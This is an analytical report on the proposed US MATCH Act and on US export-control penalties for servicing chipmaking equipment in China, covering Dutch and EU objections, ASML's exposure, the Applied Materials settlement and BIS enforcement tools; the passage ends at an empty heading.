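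The clearest sign that the servicing clauses survived the committee is Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), which reported in late November that the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had comparable restrictions on equipment exports "and servicing". But Xinhua may have been describing the original text, which had been public since April. By late November, the Dutch government was trying to have the measure removed from the defence bill.

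On 8 December a senior House Republican released a new text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes a version of the MATCH Act. It cites Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that negotiators had softened the original, but that the Act would still require a ban on the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that suppliers may currently sell to China.

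McGuire's description fits the introduced bill's controls on equipment and components but doesn't mention engineers, so it is unclear whether the servicing ban survived. If only the export controls remain, a Dutch engineer could keep repairing an installed scanner as long as the work used no American parts or know-how, and Congress would have dropped the part of the bill that matters most for machines already in China. Suppliers will need to know whether the final text still requires a licence for work on equipment "located in" a covered facility, and whether that work includes remote advice.

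Neither the committee's announcement nor the report by Shepardson and Freifeld mentions a ban on running installed machines or a new penalty for servicing them. But both are short summaries of long texts and may have left out such provisions.

The MATCH Act was not yet law as of 8 December 2026. Earlier that day, IO+ reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had warned that the act was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. The release of the defence bill made a delay less likely, and the House could vote within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had now signalled support for the package of chip bills. Both chambers still have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it, so Congress could yet drop or rewrite the MATCH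 Act.

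## The case for leaving servicing to each supplier's own government

The Dutch government agrees with Washington that some Chinese fabs should not get certain chipmaking equipment, but objects to Washington deciding which fabs a Dutch company may supply or service. The European Commission takes the same view. Japan appears to have said much less in public, but it has similar reasons for concern.

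### The Dutch argument

In May, the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma (2026), wrote in his answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, that every country is responsible for its own export control law. He wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and has adopted its own controls. He called these controls "surgical", meaning that they address specific security risks and unwanted end uses. Under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, the main European law on such exports, Dutch controls do not single out any country, and officials judge each application on its merits.

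Dutch officials can refuse a licence for SMIC because of what the company would do with the item, but not simply because it is Chinese. The MATCH Act calls for allies to adopt countrywide controls and a policy of denial. The Netherlands might not meet that standard even if it refused every request to supply SMIC's advanced fabs, because its officials would still have to judge each new application on its merits.

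Supporters of the bill complain that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their competitors. Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote in June that talks among supplier countries help create a level playing field. Such talks won't satisfy companies such as Lam Research. The main forum for them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, so any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block a decision. Washington has also made negotiation harder. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

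Dutch ministers became blunter in November, as the bill's chances improved. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that this was a matter of national interest (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026).

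In the same debate, Sjoerdsma said that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). That is the worst case, because ASML makes simpler "dry" scanners, which project the pattern through air, as well as immersion scanners. Unless BIS added the dry scanners to the bill's countrywide controls, ASML could still sell and service them at an independent Chinese fab that makes only older chips.

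The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step. It warned that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperkin* (2026). In the motion behind the letter, parliament asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", which leaves room for a narrower one. On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that the cabinet would write as well. He called the bill extremely unwise and, given existing rules and agreements, unnecessary (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). IO+ reported that Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

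### The European Commission and Japan

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after a ministers' meeting on 30 November that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on one another. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at that meeting, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct interest because two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

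Šefčovič also called the EU's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His claim is easier to defend if leakage means illegal exports. According to IO+, Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now running in China. ASML could lawfully sell many of these machines, and the bill's supporters object to such sales being legal.

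Possible illegal exports are also in dispute. In June, Bloomberg reported that US officials had told ASML they were worried China might have extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology, which the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship there. Sjoerdsma (2026), answering parliamentary questions in July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, said the Dutch authorities had no reason to take enforcement action at that point. He agreed with Hoogeveen that neither unproven allegations nor foreign pressure should steer Dutch export controls.

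Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would face the same US rules as ASML if Japan failed to match American controls. CSIS says Japan and the Netherlands, partly because of US pressure, have taken "often discreet" steps to stop their toolmakers supplying and servicing advanced Chinese fabs, while trying to limit Chinese retaliation. Discretion may protect the companies, but it weakens their governments' case in Washington because members of Congress can't easily check which sales and servicing an ally has stopped.

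### What Dutch and Japanese law now requires

The Netherlands has required licences for some immersion scanners since 1 September 2023, starting with ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. A year later it added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Both the Netherlands and Japan have controlled items that the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't cover, although CSIS maintains that they can't. The Dutch scanner rules are national measures under the EU regulation, which lets a member state add items for reasons of public security.

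A Dutch supplier's obligations depend on what it provides:

- **Software and know-how.** The Dutch rules cover software and technology designed for using the listed machines. In EU export control law, "use" includes maintenance and repair, so an update or a proprietary repair procedure can need a licence.
- **Spare parts.** ASML has needed Dutch licences for at least some of these. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the government was unlikely to renew certain ASML licences for servicing and spare parts in China when they expired at the end of that year.
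- **Labour.** The EU regulation covers "technical assistance", including repairs, but mainly when it is linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Making 7-nanometre chips does not meet that test on its own.

A Dutch engineer who recalibrates a scanner in Shanghai and brings no controlled items would therefore not normally need a Dutch licence. Sjoerdsma wrote to parliament that the MATCH Act could introduce a licence requirement for maintaining machines already delivered, which suggests that Dutch law has no such general requirement now.

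Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Its foreign trade law also requires permission to transfer listed technology, including software. A Tokyo Electron engineer may therefore need a Japanese licence to send a controlled repair procedure to a Chinese fab, but apparently not to clean a chamber there. Like the Dutch rules, Japan's don't name China as a target.

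Few licensing decisions are public. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first EUV delivery to China. At the start of 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two advanced immersion models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Both decisions concerned new machines. Sjoerdsma told parliament in July that the cabinet does not discuss individual companies in public, so outsiders can't tell how many service licences it has granted or refused.

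CSIS also argues that the two countries would need lengthy legislation to join a stricter regime. However, the first Dutch scanner rule took effect 177 days after the government announced it on 8 March 2023. That is longer than the bill's 150 days but within its possible extension. A ban on servicing labour would probably take more work, because the Netherlands would need a new legal basis for it.

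### A Dutch engineer, a Dutch machine and US law

International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and the conduct of its nationals abroad. When ASML sends a Dutch engineer to repair a Dutch scanner in Shanghai, China can claim jurisdiction because the work happens there, and the Netherlands can claim it because the engineer and the employer are Dutch. The United States has neither basis. States sometimes claim wider jurisdiction on the grounds that conduct abroad threatens their security or has effects at home, but other states often reject such claims when the conduct is legal where it happens.

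The US answers that the scanner depends on American technology, such as Cymer's laser, and that a company using such technology in its product accepts American conditions on what happens to that product. Exporters and their governments routinely attach such conditions, and the Netherlands has little basis for objecting to the principle.

The argument is weaker when the conditions were imposed after the purchase. If ASML bought a laser in 2018 without any restriction on servicing the finished scanner, it's hard to see how ASML accepted one. The same argument would also let Germany claim authority over the same engineer, because Zeiss makes the scanner's lenses. Germany might then order ASML to do the repair that Washington had forbidden.

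These objections have much less force against the bill's other method, which is to put conditions on exports of American components. If Cymer could supply lasers only on condition that ASML did not service certain fabs, ASML would find it very hard to refuse, because losing American lasers would hurt it far more than giving up its service contracts in China. ASML might therefore withdraw its engineers even if the Dutch were right about jurisdiction.

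When MPs asked whether European law could protect companies from such foreign rules, Sjoerdsma said it offered several options but declined to speculate about using them against the MATCH Act. The best-known option is the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign laws, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added the MATCH Act to that list, ASML would have to break either European or American law whenever the two conflicted.

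Washington might also choose not to enforce the act strictly. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively to apply it, but points out that a more hawkish administration could use it later. That uncertainty would make it hard for ASML to promise a customer several years of maintenance.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

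The United States tried something similar against the Soviet Union. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies were then making turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, some with General Electric parts or designs. In June 1982 Reagan extended the controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts.

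The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their US origin therefore gave the United States no authority over the Europeans who held them. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to obey the US rules. The US Commerce Department responded with denial orders against Dresser's subsidiary and other European suppliers. Reagan lifted the controls in November, less than five months after extending them.

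A Dutch court also ruled on the extended controls. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver seismic sensors bound for the Soviet Union because of the embargo. The district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them, finding that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale. Although this was an interim ruling by a lower court, a Chinese fab with a service contract under Dutch law would surely cite it if ASML stopped work because of the MATCH Act.

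In both disputes, the US government used American technology as grounds for restricting European companies' existing business. The MATCH Act would go further in one respect by covering an engineer's labour even when the engineer brings nothing American.

The comparison is less useful for predicting who would win. In 1982 the allies disagreed about whether the pipeline was dangerous, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict chipmaking equipment. Some of the American turbine parts had reached Europe before the ban, while ASML needs a continuing supply of lasers and laser parts. Reagan could also end the dispute by himself, but a president who wanted to drop the MATCH Act's requirements would have to work within conditions set by Congress.

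### What a supplier risks in China

The Chinese commerce ministry's Blocking Rules of 2021 cover foreign laws that unjustifiably stop a Chinese company from doing normal business with a company in a third country. They fit ASML, which is Dutch, better than KLA, which is American, because a US law that stops ASML from servicing SMIC interferes with business between China and the Netherlands. The ministry can forbid compliance with such a law, and Chinese companies can sue for their losses.

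China added to these powers in 2026. A new decree allows countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws and provides for a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out those laws. Sjoerdsma warned parliament that the countermeasures could apply outside China. According to IO+, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties under this year's decrees. CSIS reports that separate supply-chain regulations from April bring China's export controls and anti-sanctions powers into one framework.

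If ASML stopped maintaining SMIC's scanners because of the MATCH Act, SMIC could sue for breach of contract, and the Chinese government could put ASML on its list or restrict ASML's other business in China. Dutch MPs asked whether breach-of-contract claims were a realistic risk. In reply, Sjoerdsma described the bill but did not assess that risk.

The risk to ASML would probably be smaller if the Dutch government had refused the licence. ASML would then be obeying the law of its own country, so China's rules on extraterritorial measures would apply less clearly. This is a practical reason to leave servicing to the supplier's government, although the Netherlands would still be exposed to Chinese retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China's retaliation disrupted supply chains so badly that Honda had to shut plants in Mexico, according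 to CSIS.

China does not appear to have publicly used its blocking or counter-sanctions rules against a chip-equipment company for stopping service. KLA and Lam Research withdrew from YMTC in 2022, when the Blocking Rules were already in force, and no penalty under those rules is publicly known. But the withdrawals predate the 2026 decrees, which China may be more willing to use against a Dutch company than against an American one.

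Two recent Chinese measures against Japan are poor evidence on this point because neither was a response to a toolmaker withdrawing its engineers. In June, China put 40 Japanese organisations on export control and watch lists, citing national security (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September, it demanded deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chemical used in chipmaking (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Chan and Yamaguchi link the countries' strained relations to Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan.

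### ASML's exposure

ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share at 33%, while CSIS puts it at 27%. The two figures probably measure different things. ASML's quarterly results break down only machine sales by region, and China's share of those was 33%. The 27% figure looks like China's share of total sales, including servicing.

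If so, the gap between the two gives a rough estimate of what ASML earns from servicing in China. ASML sold about €24.5 billion of machines in 2025. China's 33% share of that was about €8.1 billion, and its 27% share of total sales was about €8.8 billion. The difference of €0.7 billion would be servicing and upgrades, although rounding alone could put it anywhere from about €0.5 billion to €1 billion. IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual estimate of the service revenue at stake.

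A ban on servicing alone would therefore directly cost ASML roughly 2% to 4% of its revenue. IO+ also reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. That would be more than €4.5 billion on 2025 sales, several times what servicing in China appears to bring in. The figure makes more sense for a ban that also stopped new sales, or for one that led Chinese customers to stop buying machines they could not get repaired.

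ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% in 2026. Quell reports that the company's net profit was €5 billion in the third quarter alone, so it could afford to lose its Chinese service income. The Dutch MP Nicole Maes has called the MATCH Act "disastrous for ASML", but that is more plausible if the company loses the whole Chinese market than if it loses only its service income there.

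Cutting off ASML's machines or servicing could also raise memory prices for buyers outside China. CSIS warns that it would reduce output at the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC during a worldwide shortage, after memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

Dassen's longer-term objection is that restrictions will push Chinese companies to develop competing machines faster. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China will try to push ASML out of the market anyway. CSIS reports that China has already required fabs to source at least half of their equipment domestically since December 2025. But Chinese companies still supply only about 1% of the lithography equipment the country needs, so ASML is unlikely to lose this business to them soon.

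## Which penalties exist and whom they can reach

BIS can fine a company that breaks the EAR, refer it to the Justice Department for prosecution, or cut it off from American goods. American and allied toolmakers usually pay their fines because they do business in the United States and need BIS licences. A Chinese fab with few American assets can ignore a fine, so BIS's strongest measure against it is to forbid others from supplying it or servicing its machines.

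A non-exhaustive search of news coverage and BIS's 2026 settlements found no penalty for servicing or using chipmaking equipment already installed in a Chinese fab. Every SMIC case it found was about supplying goods.

### Civil fines and prosecution

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a civil fine for each violation of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to its *Penalties*. The fixed amount dates from January 2025, and BIS normally adjusts it for inflation every year. It had apparently not changed by February 2026, when the head of BIS enforcement testified to Congress that it was about $374,000 (US Department of Commerce, 2026).

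The maximum fine is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If an American company charges $50,000 to send an engineer to SMIC with diagnostic software that needed a licence, twice the invoice is $100,000, so the maximum is $374,474. If the company ships a $5 million module without a licence, the maximum is $10 million.

A fine is harder to calculate when a fab unlawfully runs its own machine, because there is no invoice to show what the use was worth. Under the settlement guidance in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 766*, officials who can't establish a transaction's value may consider the market value of the items or the economic benefit to the company. For an etcher worth $8 million, BIS might therefore seek twice its value, or $16 million. The fab could reply that it had made no transaction, so only the fixed amount applied. BIS does not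 appear to have tested this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often doesn't have to show that a company knew it was breaking the law, because the general ban on prohibited conduct in its *Part 764* has no knowledge requirement. But if BIS charges someone with using or servicing an item connected with a violation, it must prove that the person knew about that violation.

BIS ordinarily has five years from a violation to start a case, so a supplier that made an unlicensed delivery in 2021 may already be safe from a fine for it. But a fab that knowingly keeps using the machine could commit a new violation with each use.

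Criminal cases require wilful conduct. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. US authorities can arrest an American engineer who comes home from Shanghai, as they arrested the owner of a California technology company in October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). They can't easily reach a Chinese manager who stays in China, because the two countries have no extradition treaty. The Netherlands has an extradition treaty with the United States, but it generally covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and Dutch law doesn't normally require a licence for repair work alone.

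The Justice Department has prosecuted at least one Chinese fab, though not for breaking export controls. In 2018 it charged the memory maker Fujian Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner UMC with stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron. UMC, which had American customers to protect, pleaded guilty and paid $60 million. Jinhua went to trial in San Francisco, and a judge acquitted it in 2024.

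BIS's enforcement chief told Congress that the current fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". By comparison, the maximum fine for an illegal arms export is about $1.2 million per transaction. A bill from Texas Republican Keith Self would raise the fixed maximum for commercial goods to the same level and the alternative maximum to four times the transaction's value, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). Higher limits would mainly affect companies that already pay their fines.

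### The Applied Materials case

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay the largest known penalty for supplying equipment to a Chinese fab. The company makes ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. As its trade staff prepared for possible restrictions on SMIC in spring 2020, they began planning to finish some of the machines in South Korea.

Applied Materials made its last unlicensed direct shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on 21 September 2020. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for this equipment. The next day, according to the BIS order, a managing director told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

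When SMIC ordered an implanter, workers in Gloucester partly built its main modules and sent them to Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish them. Workers there finished and tested most of the modules, but some were only stored before going to China unaltered. Applied's Korean subsidiary shipped the equipment to SMIC's fabs, where installers joined it to an enclosure and an automation unit from Singapore.

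Applied was also applying for licences to ship directly from Gloucester. It feared that SMIC would turn to competitors while the applications were pending, which would cost Applied $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales. It estimated that losing all its SMIC business would cost more than $1 billion a year.

Applied's trade staff thought the Korean work had turned the implanters into foreign products. They relied on "substantial transformation", a customs test of whether work in another country has made goods into something new. Officials use it to determine the origin of goods for tariffs. Applied's version gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea. When a shipment passed this version of the test, staff manually overrode the block in the company's compliance software. They also believed the finished machines fell below the EAR's threshold for controlled American content.

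BIS rejected this reasoning because the customs test is not in the EAR. Production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts had come from Gloucester, so the equipment was still American when it left Korea. The content threshold did not apply because it covers only foreign-made goods.

Applied's mistake was partly understandable. According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), the EAR don't define "U.S. origin" or "foreign made", and companies had widely used the customs test instead. BIS still hasn't explained how much work abroad would make a machine foreign. But Applied was taking an obvious risk, because it had received a specific warning about SMIC and had licence applications pending.

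BIS counted 54 completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth $118,450,150, and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, for a total of $126,250,150. The statutory maximum penalty was twice that, or $252,500,300. One of the attempts took place in November 2020, before SMIC was on the Entity List, so that charge was based only on the is-informed letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely fines a company the maximum in a settlement, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. In *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), BIS called the penalty its second-highest ever, a ranking that must leave out the $1 billion it collected from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. BIS also said that the employees and executives responsible no longer worked for Applied. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed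 their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

Applied must also complete two audits, for 2026 and 2027, of its controlled shipments of chipmaking equipment to and within China. BIS imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it, and can activate it if Applied misses the payment or an audit.

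BIS penalized Applied for new deliveries, not for servicing or using a machine. It described how the implanters were installed but brought no charge over the installation. A servicing charge would have been harder to prove because BIS would have had to show that Applied knew of a violation, and Applied thought the deliveries were lawful.

### How other penalties compare

Applied's fine was also high compared with the value of the goods. The table includes two cases from outside the chip-equipment business, one over Seagate's sales of disk drives and the other over sales by the German engineering group Bosch. Bosch sent sensors and software to Huawei without a licence between 2020 and 2024, according to *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (Evertiq, 2026). The value of those sales is from *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*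 (Morales, 2026).

| Company | What it supplied | Value | Fine | Fine as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Ion implanters to SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Exyte | Flowmeters and other parts to SMIC | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Bosch | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Seagate | Disk drives to Huawei | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
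| GlobalFoundries | Wafers to a SMIC affiliate | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, settled in 2024 after reporting 74 unlicensed shipments itself. Exyte also reported its own violations, but a little over a year later it paid a far larger share of the value of the goods involved. Two cases don't establish a trend, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) also finds that penalties are rising. It adds that the government has cut back on training companies to comply. Such training matters for firms like Exyte, whose Chinese subsidiary didn't realise that US rules covered sales between two companies in China.

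In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil cases over sales to a Chinese military university. The outcome is a guide to the size of penalties but has little bearing on installed equipment, because Cadence's products are used to design chips, not make them.

The case closest to servicing is a small one against Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company that sold soft brushes to two SMIC companies. It agreed to pay more than $1.5 million, according to the research company Kharon. Fabs use these brushes to scrub wafers in cleaning machines and replace them when they wear out, so Coastal was probably helping to keep installed equipment running. But its offence was supplying the brushes without a licence, and BIS could not have brought the same case against someone who only fitted them, unless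 that person knew of the violation.

### What a denial order would forbid

The suspended order against Applied contains the same servicing clause as the Russian airline orders. If BIS activated the order, nobody could service Applied-owned equipment exported from the United States, or use items exported from the United States to service Applied's other equipment.

The clause covers only the denied company's own property, so it would not stop a third party from repairing an Applied etcher that belongs to SMIC. The order would bar Applied from transactions involving American exports, so it could no longer send American parts or updates to customers abroad, who provided about 90% of its revenue in the period BIS investigated. BIS would be very reluctant to activate an order that could do so much damage to a leading American toolmaker.

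If BIS issued a standard denial order against SMIC, the clause would cover the machines in SMIC's fabs. An American service company could not even clean an etcher that SMIC had imported from California. The order would close the gap in section 744.6 that apparently lets Americans work on American machines if they supply only labour.

A Dutch company could not service the Californian etcher either, even if its engineer brought nothing American. The company could still recalibrate a Dutch scanner, but only if it used nothing subject to the EAR that had been exported from the United States. Read literally, that condition rules out even an American measuring instrument or a laptop running controlled American software. BIS would not have to prove that the engineer knew of an earlier violation, because breaching a denial order is itself an offence.

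The same bans would apply to a Chinese service company, but BIS would struggle to enforce them. A company that works only in China and needs nothing from the United States has little to fear from a fine. BIS could issue a denial order against that company too, or extend SMIC's order to it if the two were affiliated. This would make American parts harder to get, but it wouldn't physically stop the company's engineers from working. If the company obeyed BIS, it could face legal action in China for helping to enforce a foreign restriction.

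The clause has a gap for American-brand machines built abroad, since it covers only items exported from the United States. If an American toolmaker built an etcher in Malaysia and shipped it straight to Shanghai, the etcher could be subject to the EAR without ever having been exported from the United States. A Dutch or Chinese company could apparently repair it without violating the clause, as long as the work involved nothing exported from the United States. American toolmakers have large factories in South-East Asia, so the gap could cover many machines.

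BIS can issue a denial order to punish a violation, or for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. It can also issue a temporary order when "necessary in the public interest" to prevent an imminent violation. A temporary order needs no prior hearing and lasts up to 180 days. BIS can renew it repeatedly, for up to a year at a time if the apparent violations continue.

BIS would probably base a temporary order against SMIC on unlicensed chip deliveries to Huawei. Although the evidence would be about chips, the order would apply to every American-exported machine SMIC owned, however it had arrived. Such an order is the most powerful tool BIS has for installed equipment, and BIS could use it without waiting for the MATCH Act.

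BIS appears never to have issued a denial order against a Chinese fab. The best comparison is its order against ZTE, which had admitted shipping American goods to Iran and then misled BIS about disciplining the employees involved. BIS activated a suspended denial order in April 2018. Within weeks, ZTE announced it had stopped its main operations because it could no longer get American components. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow.

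Shortly before lifting its denial order against ZTE, BIS temporarily allowed companies to maintain and update ZTE equipment that was already in use. This suggests that a denial order otherwise restricts such work on installed equipment.

BIS has not publicly explained why it hasn't taken the same step against SMIC. SMIC's Entity listing already restricts supplies, so an order would mainly add limits on servicing, including work by allied companies. It would therefore cause much the same argument with the Netherlands as the MATCH Act, at least over American machines and parts.

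### Restrictions that need no violation

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without showing that the company has broken any law. BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A listing carries no fine and has no fixed end date. It prohibits unlicensed supplies but doesn't prohibit an engineer from working on a machine, so it affects servicing much less than a denial order would.

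An is-informed letter is quicker and can go to a single supplier. BIS sent Applied a letter about SMIC because it saw an "unacceptable risk" that the equipment would be used for military purposes. The fab receives no penalty, but a supplier that ignores the letter faces the ordinary fines.

BIS can also refuse a licence or attach conditions to one. It can later revise, suspend or revoke any licence, according to eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) lists weak controls after a licence is granted among the failings BIS is now pursuing.

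### Licences for Samsung and SK Hynix

Licences give BIS much more influence over foreign-owned fabs in China than over SMIC. Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Both companies rely on American equipment and have large interests in the United States.

Until the end of 2025, these fabs had standing permissions, known as validated end-user authorisations, that let suppliers send them approved American equipment and parts without a new licence for each shipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the permissions from 31 December. It said it intended to license what the companies needed to operate their existing fabs, but not what they needed to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It then granted both companies annual licences for 2026.

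Samsung and SK Hynix now need an annual US licence to install American equipment in China, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which cites Reuters. If BIS refused to renew the licences, the fabs could keep running the machines they had, but suppliers could no longer send the American parts and updates that need a licence.

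Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading their Chinese plants, although BIS's stated policy would have frozen the technology there. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported that both companies were increasing spending on equipment for existing NAND lines through 2027. In October Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington. BIS has therefore probably approved some upgrades, or at least not objected. The public reports don't show which machines BIS's licences cover, and the companies may be using Korean or Japanese tools for part of the work.

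BIS has been stricter about expansion. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, applied for a licence to install NAND equipment in unused space at Dalian. It made a planned US investment conditional on getting the licence, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *World’s most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026). TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) puts the investment at about $45 billion, for two fabs in Marcy, New York.

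*US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reported that Washington was still withholding approval in early November, with a deadline for American tax incentives at the end of the year. On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm had given up its option to lease the New York site. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed the Reuters report and presented the setback as proof that US controls harm American industry. One case doesn't prove this, especially as SK Hynix chose to link the two projects, but refusing the licence did have a downside for the United States.

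BIS could also use annual licences to limit what foreign-owned fabs make, for instance by allowing them to use an American etcher only for a specified generation of memory. A fab that used the etcher for a newer generation would break a licence condition, so BIS wouldn't have to rely on the disputed definition of an in-country transfer.

### Where BIS could collect a fine

BIS can charge a Chinese fab by sending a letter by courier to its last known address, and even an attempted delivery counts as notice. If the fab doesn't answer within 30 days, BIS can ask an administrative law judge to accept the allegations as fact and recommend a sanction. BIS could obtain a large fine this way without anyone from the fab appearing.

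The government would need to find assets within reach of an American court to collect a penalty. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to help. ZTE paid because it urgently needed American components and BIS was willing to restore them. SMIC has already been on the Entity List for six years, so it would have little reason to pay unless BIS offered to ease its restrictions.

Allied suppliers are easier to fine because they need American goods, and BIS can make future licences depend on payment. Exyte and Bosch both settled, although Germany has no comparable rules on sales between two companies inside China. But BIS can fine suppliers only for a violation, and a Dutch engineer who brings nothing American to an ordinary repair normally doesn't commit one.

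| Tool | American supplier | Allied supplier | Chinese fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | Collectable | Usually collectable if the supplier has US business or needs licences | Collectable only from US assets, or if the fab wants restrictions eased |
| Criminal prosecution | Court can fine the company and imprison staff | Possible if the company or its staff come within US reach | Little effect while people and assets stay in China |
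| Denial order | Stops its exports and most of its service business abroad | Cuts off American parts, software and technology | Cuts off supply and bars others from servicing American-exported machines |
| Entity listing | Not normally used | Possible but politically unlikely; would cut off American supply | Cuts off supply but doesn't ban labour alone |
| Is-informed letter | Requires a licence at once; fine collectable if ignored | Same, for items or work covered by US law | Cuts off supply through the companies that receive the letters |
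| Licence refusal or conditions | Stops the delivery or limits its use | Stops American parts and software | Cuts off supply; foreign-owned fabs may get yearly licences with limits |

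## Whether the government can prove what an installed machine is used for

The same immersion scanner can print 28-nanometre chips and layers of a 7-nanometre chip on the same day. Chinese fabs make the finer patterns by processing the same layer several times, which requires only different settings on the scanner. The fab keeps the records of which wafers went through the machine on its own computers in China.

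BIS can often make its case without those records. Under section 744.23, a supplier's liability depends on what the building makes and what the supplier knew about it, so BIS doesn't have to show what any one machine was used for. The hardest case to prove would be one against a fab for moving a machine from older chips to advanced ones, because BIS would have to show that the use changed and roughly when.

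### What BIS must show about knowledge

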